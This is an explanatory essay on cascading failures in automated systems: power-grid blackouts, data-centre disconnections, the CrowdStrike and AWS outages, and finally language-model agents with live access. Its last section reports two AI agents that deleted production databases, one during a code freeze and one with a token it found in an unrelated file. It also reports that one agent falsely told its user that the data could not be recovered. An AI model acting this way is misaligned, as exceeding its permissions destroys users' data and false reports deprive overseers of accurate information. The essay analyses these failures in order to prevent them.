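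When *n* equal lines share a load, they can survive the loss of one only if each carries no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its rating. For four lines rated at 100 MW, that limit is 75 MW each, and at 76 MW the first failure causes the other three to fail. The average number of further failures per failure, *r*, therefore varies with demand, and can jump after a small rise while every line is still well within its rating.

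Operators can stop such a cascade by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers. The amount they have to cut grows quickly with each lost line. For the city using 320 MW, the figures are:

| Lines still working | Load on each line | Cut needed to bring every line within its rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 MW | none |
| 3 | 107 MW | 20 MW |
| 2 | 160 MW | 120 MW |
| 1 | 320 MW | 220 MW |

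After the first failure, cutting off 6% of demand would save the other 94%. After the second, the cut is 38%.

Real lines do not share power equally, and most can exceed their normal rating for a while. But the same reasoning is behind a basic rule of North American grid operation. Operators must always keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single line or generator, and after such a loss they have 30 minutes to prepare it for the next one.

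### Ohio, 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand and left about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. At 15:05 the grid there could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

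By then FirstEnergy's operators had been working without alarms for about 50 minutes. The software that warned them when equipment tripped or neared a limit had stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server automatically took over, but the stalled program was transferred with everything else, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The technicians did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

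The operators were not alerted that the alarm program had stopped issuing warnings, so they took the lack of warnings to mean that all was well. The program could not open a breaker or redirect power, but it did harm because the people who could do so relied on it.

Three large transmission lines then failed within 36 minutes. The first tripped at 15:05 while carrying 44% of its rated load, the second at 15:32 at 88%, and the third at 15:41 at 93% of its emergency rating. Each had touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Contact with a tree causes a short circuit, so the relays correctly disconnected the lines. Their power moved to smaller lines, which grew hot, sagged and began to fail. These failures blacked out about 600 MW of demand around Akron.

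People outside FirstEnergy could see parts of the problem. A neighbouring company, AEP, phoned at 14:32 to report that a line linking the two companies had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but its program for assessing the state of the grid was not working properly because it lacked current information about a line outside FirstEnergy's territory. FirstEnergy's operators did not accept that their lines were down until 15:42.

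FirstEnergy's operators still had about 20 minutes to act. The investigators' modelling indicated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron would have prevented the wider blackout. That was 22% of the area's demand, but only 2.4% of what the blackout eventually cut off. It would have been a drastic step for operators who had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator, and they did not try it. The company also had no automatic system to shed load when lines were overloaded and voltage was low.

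The turning point came at 16:05:57, when a fourth large line, Sammis–Star, tripped although nothing had touched it. Its relay estimated the line's impedance (its opposition to the flow of current) by dividing the voltage by the current. In a short circuit the voltage falls and the current rises sharply, so the result is low. Sammis–Star was carrying 120% of its rated current at about 91% of normal voltage, which made the reading about a quarter lower than it would be at full voltage and rated current (0.91 / 1.2 = 0.76). A backup setting called zone 3, intended to catch distant short circuits, treated this as a fault. The investigators wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do."

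### Seven minutes of relay trips

Only a few more lines tripped in the next three minutes, but then the pace increased sharply. Many of the lines that failed in Ohio and Michigan tripped on zone 3 settings, which left operators less time to recognise what was happening. Once the direct routes into northern Ohio and eastern Michigan were lost, power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit surged the other way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan had been about 300 MW, and it reached 3,700 MW at 16:10:39.

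Relays along its path responded to the surge as if it were a short circuit. By 16:10:45 they had separated the north-east from the rest of the eastern North American grid, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. New Brunswick's electricity company had built an automatic scheme to disconnect generators if the province's link to New England failed. The surge triggered this scheme while the link was still intact, disconnecting 380 MW of generation.

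Automation contributed to the blackout in two ways. The alarm failure hid a manageable problem for more than half an hour after the first line tripped, and the relays then spread it across a region too quickly for anyone to stop it. People also contributed by neglecting the trees, discounting the phone calls and not shedding load. Engineers had chosen the relay settings, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that nobody had coordinated them across the region to limit a cascade.

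Automation also kept the blackout from growing. The relays that cut off the north-east protected the grid to the south and west, and no operator had to order the separation. Inside the isolated area, automatic load shedding helped maintain power in most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces. About half of western New York also kept its power.

At around 16:10, automatic systems shed about 1,300 MW of load in the Cleveland area, but the local frequency was already collapsing and Cleveland lost power anyway. A slightly larger cut five minutes earlier would probably have prevented the whole cascade.

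### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal spread as rising voltage disconnected generators, a process that didn't require overloaded lines. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was everything their mainland grids were supplying, according to Digital Substation. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

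Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spain relied on its power stations to absorb much of its grid's reactive power. When a station disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose, which made overvoltage protection more likely to disconnect other stations.

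In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to oscillate between parts of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports from Spain and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Because these plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, they also absorbed less reactive power, when absorbing more would have helped lower the voltage.

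| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces begin to disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays cut the alternating-current lines to France |
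| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The alternating-current lines to France were lost 24 seconds after the first trip, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between their first line failure and the start of the wider cascade.

Some of the protection was too sensitive. The expert panel found plants with disconnection limits below the required levels, and some that disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. That is below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe. Spanish rules also let the grid reach 435 kV at times but required some plants to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left little room for error.

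The emergency systems were designed to respond to a shortage of generation by automatically shedding load, and they did so. But shedding load also tends to raise the voltage, because the lines carry less power. ENTSO-E reports that load shedding could not stop the blackout because the cause was overvoltage. Simulations for the panel also indicated that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

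Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but control-room operators had to switch them on by hand. Some had been off since the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest in those last seconds. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

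Most of the human failures had come much earlier. Nobody had made sure that protection settings across the country met the rules. Several large conventional power stations met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty under the rules. Regulators had also let renewable plants run in the fixed-ratio mode. The panel was not asked to assign legal responsibility, so its report does not apportion blame among the grid operator, the plant owners and the regulators.

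One of its recommendations is to control the shunt reactors automatically. Spain's grid could disconnect a power station without human approval, but it needed that approval to switch on a reactor that might have kept the station connected. Adding this simple automation would probably have made the grid safer.

The automatic separation from France protected other countries. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe was unaffected.

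### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Customers' automatic protection can also disturb a grid. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia, and data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnected themselves from the grid and kept running on batteries and backup generators. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, traces most of the lost demand to two automatic routines that worked as intended.

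The first was on the power line. Many faults clear by themselves, so after a trip the equipment reconnects the line to check whether the fault has gone. This fault was permanent. Each end of the line tried to reconnect three times, and the first attempts at the two ends coincided. Together with the initial fault, these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

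The second routine was in the data centres. Their backup equipment can supply power during a single voltage dip and then switch back to the grid. But many data centres also count dips, and after several in a short time, typically three in a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until a person reconnects them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

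This was a common-mode failure, since the data centres reacted to the same voltage dips under similar rules and did not damage one another. A longer pause between reconnection attempts might have prevented most of it. The grid recovered easily. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off some equipment.

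A much larger event followed two years later, on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in a large region including Virginia, a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56, and data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected. The loss of their demand raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW to disconnect. This second wave was a true cascade step, but a weak one, because only about 0.37 MW disconnected for every megawatt in the first. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on its system at the time.

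PJM's staff reduced generation and restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, less than the 30 the standard allows. The event did no serious harm to the grid, but it was about two and a half times the size of the 2024 one. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were disconnecting too early after a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

### What regulators have done

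After the 2003 blackout, the US and Canadian investigators called above all for mandatory reliability rules, because NERC could not then enforce its standards. US law now makes those standards enforceable once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. But they apply mainly to companies that generate and deliver electricity. Data centres are customers, and as of August 2026 they did not have to register with NERC or meet its standards.

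NERC set up a group on large electricity users in August 2024, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). Its first measures were advisory. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a rare high-level alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asking grid companies to take seven steps to manage the risk from data centres and similar users. Companies had to answer 33 questions by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the steps themselves, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

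FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia event, requires NERC to submit its first standards for computing facilities by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. FERC said that voluntary timelines do not give enough certainty. NERC must also propose which facilities have to register. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), NERC's draft covered sites that take power at 60 kV or more and have a connected load of at least 20 MW, including at least 1 MW of computing.

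The first standards will not include a "ride-through" rule, the requirement most relevant to the Virginia events. This rule would set how large a change in voltage or frequency a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects it in 2027. Many wind and solar plants had similarly disconnected after minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Spain's experience suggests that written limits will not be enough unless somebody checks the settings.

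### Machine learning in grid control rooms

The devices that spread these failures followed fixed rules. Relays compared a measurement with a limit, load-shedding equipment responded to falling frequency, and data-centre equipment disconnected after counting three disturbances. Official accounts of the two blackouts and the Virginia events describe no machine-learning system opening a breaker or changing a power station's output. In July 2026 it was still PJM's control-room staff who directed generators to produce less. These accounts cover only a few grids, so they cannot rule out machine-learning systems with more control elsewhere.

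Grid operators use machine learning mainly for forecasting, especially of demand and of wind and solar output. Engineers have also developed programs that recommend actions, such as switching a line, which an operator can accept or reject. Learned systems appear to control large transmission grids directly only in rare or experimental cases.

A poor forecast usually does limited damage, because operators keep reserves and update their plans during the day. Several large Midwestern grid operators underestimated demand on each of the four days up to the 2003 blackout, yet the grid was still secure at 15:05 on the last day. Advice is riskier if operators depend on it. FirstEnergy's alarm program only gave information, but it did great harm when it failed without operators noticing. A much more capable advisory system could do similar harm if it failed unnoticed.

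A better adviser could have helped more in Ohio than in Spain. In Ohio, a program could have used the hour available to point out the missing lines and recommend shedding load. In Spain, no person could have read a recommendation and acted on it in the 24 seconds after the first trip. Only an automatic response would have been fast enough, and switching on a reactor when the voltage passes a set level does not require machine learning.

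### Recovery compared with orbital debris

After the 2025 Iberian blackout, Portugal's grid was fully restored by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission network by about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain was supplying 99.95% of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the national grid operator. Restoration took longer in 2003, when some parts of the United States waited four days for power and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

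Recovery was this quick because the relays had disconnected most equipment before it could be damaged. Excessive current can melt a line, and the wrong frequency can break turbine blades. A generator that disconnects in time can help restart the grid. In the formula for expected damage, protective relays raise *r*, the number of further failures, but greatly reduce *D*, the damage done by each one. If relays failed to trip during a severe disturbance, fewer healthy lines might disconnect, but repairs could take far longer.

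Restarting a grid is still difficult. Operators have to restore generation and demand together in small areas, then connect those areas. Several such attempts failed in Spain, and crews had to restore power to those regions from neighbouring ones. Restarting the grid also doesn't reverse the losses from a blackout, which for the United States in 2003 were estimated at $4 billion to $10 billion.

Satellites have no equivalent of a circuit breaker to take them safely out of the way. A collision destroys both objects, and at high altitudes the fragments can remain dangerous for centuries.

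Grid cascades also run much faster than a chain of orbital collisions would. A grid is so tightly coupled that people have almost no chance to intervene once a cascade is under way, though they can usually restore service within days. Orbital collisions would follow one another slowly enough for people to intervene, but the damage from each one could last longer than the lifetimes of the people who could have prevented it.

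## Two computing outages caused by routine automation

Some ordinary software can affect far more equipment than a grid relay, which controls one line or one generator. A single action by such software can reach millions of computers or disable a service that many companies share. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a major database service.

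### The CrowdStrike file

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. The program, called the sensor, uses small content files that list suspicious patterns. CrowdStrike issued 10 to 12 content updates a day and sent each one to all customers at once, according to testimony by Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

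The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a way to detect misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 fields of data that a content file could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the sensor didn't read the 21st field. CrowdStrike's tests and its first content files all had a wildcard there, which matches any value, so the sensor never had to look the value up. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the feature passed a stress test on 5 March and that four sets of patterns released by 24 April worked normally.

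On 19 July, a new file specified a particular value for the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validation program passed the file because it, too, was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On affected computers, the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever was in memory after the end of the list and used that as the address of the missing value. The address was invalid, and trying to read from it crashed Windows.

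Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, on which every other program depends. The same mistake in a word processor would have closed only that program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart like an ordinary program. Security companies accept the risk because kernel software can monitor the whole computer, start before most malicious programs and resist attempts to switch it off.

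CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to content files, which the company classed as configuration data, even though a content file could stop a computer as completely as faulty code could. That classification understated what the files could do, much as the 2.5-degree limit on the 737 MAX understated the system's real authority.

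Falcon also includes machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike says these content files are separate from them. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that AI did not make the decision to release the update. The failed component matched text against patterns.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. It did not affect computers that were offline throughout that time or those running Mac or Linux systems. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 devices for every minute the file was available.

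Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The others had a copy on disk, and Falcon loads early in the start-up process, so many of them crashed, restarted and crashed again. A computer had to stay running long enough to connect to CrowdStrike and download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to try a restart first, in case the download finished before the next crash. This worked for some customers after several attempts, according to Microsoft's *KB5042421*.

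Otherwise somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only essential software, then find and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,000 people. Wodecki (2024), in *Delta Faces $500M Loss After CrowdStrike IT Outage Grounded Flights*, reports that Delta Air Lines had to repair more than half of its IT systems by hand, which took days.

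CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair method on 22 July, and Meyers said most of the recovery was automated. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

### Flights, hospitals and emergency calls

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to a company filing that Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces. In the filing, Delta estimates extra costs of $170 million, mainly for customers' expenses and crews, and a saving of $50 million on fuel. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta also lost $380 million in revenue. The net loss comes to $500 million, as Delta's chief executive had estimated.

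The effect on aviation as a whole is harder to isolate. Airport Technology cites 66,430 cancelled flights in July 2024 and 53,407 in June, but both totals include cancellations unrelated to the outage. The outage had little visible effect on longer-term figures. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *2024 Flight Cancellation Rate Below Pre-Pandemic Levels Heading into Labor Day Weekend* (2024) gives a cancellation rate of 1.6% for the year to late August, lower than in 2022 or before the pandemic.

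The best figures for hospitals come from Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), who were already scanning hospital networks to detect ransomware attacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. The team identified 1,098 affected services, and 239 of these directly concerned patients, such as fetal monitoring, medical imaging and access to health records. In the larger of their two sets of scans, about 58% of outages ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than two days.

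Some of these disruptions would have happened anyway, but probably not many. Tully and colleagues counted an average of six outages a day in connections to health-record systems in the two weeks before the update, and 128 on the day itself. Their scans tested whether a service responded. They could not detect whether anyone was hurt or whether staff had other ways to keep working.

Emergency call centres failed to different degrees. In Phoenix and Portland, people could still reach 911, but staff had to handle calls without their computerised dispatch systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). In Middletown, Ohio, calls did not get through. Alaska's 911 system was down for about seven hours, at least intermittently in some places, the Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported. Police in Wasilla asked people to stop making test calls to 911 because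 they were overwhelming dispatchers.

Telephone networks kept running, and the federal emergency alert systems reportedly worked normally. The outage was a common-mode failure, since the faulty file did not spread from one computer to another. Deleting the file restored the computers. Much of the damage was also limited because people could stop safely or continue with a slower method. Airlines could ground aircraft, and dispatchers in Phoenix could write down callers' details.

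### Staged release

A staged release sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working. A first stage of 1% would have exposed about 85,000 of the 8.5 million computers. The benefit depends on how long the company waits before the next stage. Suppose the stages reach 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of the machines, and the company still takes 78 minutes to notice the problem and withdraw the file.

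| Wait between stages | Share reached after 78 minutes | Computers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 100% | 8.5 million |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 4.25 million |
| 1 hour | 10% | 850,000 |
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |

With fewer machines crashing, the company might also take longer to notice, unless it monitors the first group closely.

The first group could have been much smaller. The CrowdStrike file could crash any Windows computer with a recent sensor, so a few test machines would probably have revealed the fault. Rarer faults need larger groups, and the chance of detecting one follows the same formula as the chance of at least one collision over many manoeuvres. A group of 85,000 would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one machine in 10,000, but would have only about an 8% chance of revealing one that affects one in a million.

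The sensor version with the mismatch passed a staged release in February because no content file examined the 21st field until July. CrowdStrike needed to stage the content files as well as the code.

Delaying security updates is risky, since an attacker may strike before they arrive. Customers can now choose to receive content updates early, at general release, later or not at all, and Meyers said that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice. He suggested early delivery for test systems and a longer wait for critical ones. If customers follow this advice, few of the first 85,000 machines to fail should be in emergency dispatch centres.

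At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that the security company Symantec had caused similar crashes in 2007. Symantec then adopted the same remedy, releasing updates gradually and building a way to restore a computer to a working state automatically.

CrowdStrike also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every new set of patterns. These changes make the software more reliable. Staged release limits how many computers an update can reach at once, so it should also help against unforeseen faults. The sensor still runs in the kernel, which Meyers said would be very difficult to avoid, so an individual computer could still fail just as badly.

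### How two copies of a program erased an address

The Amazon outage involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates an internet service's name into the numerical addresses computers use to find it. DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on, runs on a large and changing set of machines, so Amazon updates the database's DNS records automatically.

One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produces a new plan listing the machines to use. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in a separate group of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two Enactors interfered with each other on the night of 19 October. The plan numbers below are invented to make the order clear.

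1. The first Enactor began to apply plan 100. It checked that this plan was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing plans. The second Enactor took the newest, plan 120, and quickly applied it to all of the service's addresses.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia and replaced plan 120 with plan 100. It did not repeat its check.
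4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than 120. One of them was plan 100, which was now in use.
5. The deletion removed every numerical address from the record. It also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which program acts first. The first Enactor relied on an outdated check, much as a satellite might dodge based on another operator's old plan. Repeating the check at the moment of the change would have kept the newer plan in place. A rule against deleting any plan in use would probably have left DynamoDB with an old but working set of addresses.

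Amazon ran several Enactors to make the service more resilient, but the extra copies made this failure possible. A single Enactor that finished each plan before starting the next could not have overwritten a newer plan with an older one. The outage is much closer to Perrow's idea of a normal accident than the 737 MAX crashes were, because parts that were each sensible on their own interacted in a way their designers had apparently not anticipated.

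### Why other services stayed down

DynamoDB lost its DNS address at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Amazon's engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 am, but AWS says the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm. The original fault was present for about 18% of the disruption.

The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Those already running kept working. To start new ones, Amazon uses a program that holds a temporary lease on each physical server. The program has to check each server every few minutes to keep the lease, and the check requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired, and servers without a lease could not accept new virtual computers.

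When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts expired before they could finish, and each failed attempt created more work. Suppose such a program can process 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 4,000 in four minutes, but in a queue of 50,000 most requests expire while they wait. If the program still spends time on expired requests, it can run at full capacity and complete almost no useful work.

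Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the management program, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. Removing the original disturbance had not been enough, as in the orbital model with two stable states.

New virtual computers could then start, but the program that sends them their network settings had built up its own backlog. Many had no working connection until the backlog cleared at 10:36 am. This disrupted Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines and stop using any that fail a health check. Healthy new machines sometimes failed these checks because their network settings had not arrived. The load balancers removed them, put them back when a later check succeeded, and then removed them again.

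The repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Like the relays on overloaded lines in Ohio, this protection disconnected working equipment because of a misleading measurement. Engineers turned off the automatic response at 9:36 am, which returned the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors.

Other services could not replace lost machines while EC2 was impaired. Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, had to wait until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first fault. Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this was a cascade, because one failure led to others through these dependencies.

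### The effects and Amazon's changes

The outage disrupted Slack and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), and the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Callers to companies using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Amazon's account covers errors and delays in its own services and does not estimate physical harm, so there are no figures comparable to those for flights and hospitals in 2024.

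The division of Amazon's network into regions contained much of the failure. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region lost one way of logging in, because a defect made that method depend on a service in northern Virginia.

Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on. It also promised to test how the lease program recovers, limit incoming work when queues grow long, and cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

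A staged release on the night would not have helped, because the defect was already in the program and an unlikely sequence of delays exposed it. Each such sequence may be rare, but many are possible in a large system. AWS lists four other major disruptions in the same region between November 2020 and July 2024, roughly one a year.

### Machines that nobody can visit

In the 2024 outage, when all else failed, a person at the keyboard could start the computer without the faulty file. A satellite needs another way to recover, built in before launch. One option is a small, separate program that can start when the main software fails, receive commands and restore an earlier version. Another is automatic rollback after several failed restarts, which would not require a signal from the ground. Ordinary updates must not be able to change either one.

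Repair time also matters more in orbit. A crashed computer stays on its desk and an airline can delay flights until its systems return, but a satellite without control keeps moving through traffic. The CRASH Clock's value for May 2026 implies that if every satellite lost the ability to steer, the chance of a possible collision would be about 2% within 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file, and about 70% within three days, the time before its automated repair became available. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a correction can reach satellites that have already failed.

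Staged release is still useful in orbit, but failures in the first stage can be harder to undo. Owners could repair 85,000 crashed computers, but in a fleet of 10,000 satellites, a first stage of 1% puts 100 at risk, and a bad enough fault could permanently disable them all. It would be safer to test on a copy of the satellite on the ground and then on a few in orbit.

A group of ten satellites would reveal a fault that disables every satellite, but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing one that disables one in a hundred. The rarer fault is also much less dangerous. Dormant defects are a greater worry, because a fault like the missing 21st value could pass every stage, reach the whole fleet and then disable all of it when a later command first triggered the fault.

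## Language-model agents with access to live systems

The programs behind the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages followed steps that engineers had written in advance, whereas a language-model agent works out its own steps toward a goal that someone describes in ordinary words. The agent may take steps that nobody foresaw, including deleting a company's records. This happened in July 2025 and again in April 2026, and the people affected described both cases in enough detail to separate the model's mistake from the conditions that made it damaging.

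### How a language model comes to act

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program that runs a loop.

1. The program gives the model a task, some standing rules and a list of tools. A tool might read a file, run a command or send a request to another company's computers.
2. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which file to open.
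3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and names the next tool. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, or until a person or a preset limit stops it.

The program runs a request to list the files in a folder and a request to delete them through the same loop. It pauses before deleting the files only if its developers made it do so.

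An agent's credentials determine what it can change. Many online services recognise customers by a token, a long string of characters, and give access to anyone who presents it. An agent can therefore use any token in the files it can read, which may give it far more access than its owner intended.

A standing rule such as "never delete anything without asking" is a much weaker limit. It is part of the model's input and makes some actions less likely. But the rule is not sent to the service that handles deletion requests, so the service cannot enforce it.

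### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for people in the software business, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

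The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not get the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. According to the blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and recovered his data.

The model's two serious errors were running destructive commands during a freeze and giving false information about recovery. The commands destroyed live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. Separate databases would have limited the loss to test data. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce it.

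The second error could have done more harm than the first. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could still restore. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so it had no basis for its confident answer.

Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". According to Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He added that customers could restore a project with one click. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for not knowing about the shared database.

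Within days, Replit announced that it would separate test and live databases automatically and give the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a mode that let the agent plan but not change anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it works even if the model follows none of its instructions.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

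PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, vehicles and customer records, and it kept its data with the hosting company Railway. An AI agent destroyed PocketOS's production data on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

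1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in the credentials.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
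4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the request immediately.
5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

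More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether the data was recoverable, but it later recovered it. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
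| Model's error | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Deleted a volume to fix a credential problem |
| Permissions | Direct access to the live database | A token that covered the whole account |
| Confirmation step | None | None for requests sent by software |
| Backups | Rollback worked, but the agent said it was impossible | Volume backups vanished with the data, but copies at another site survived |

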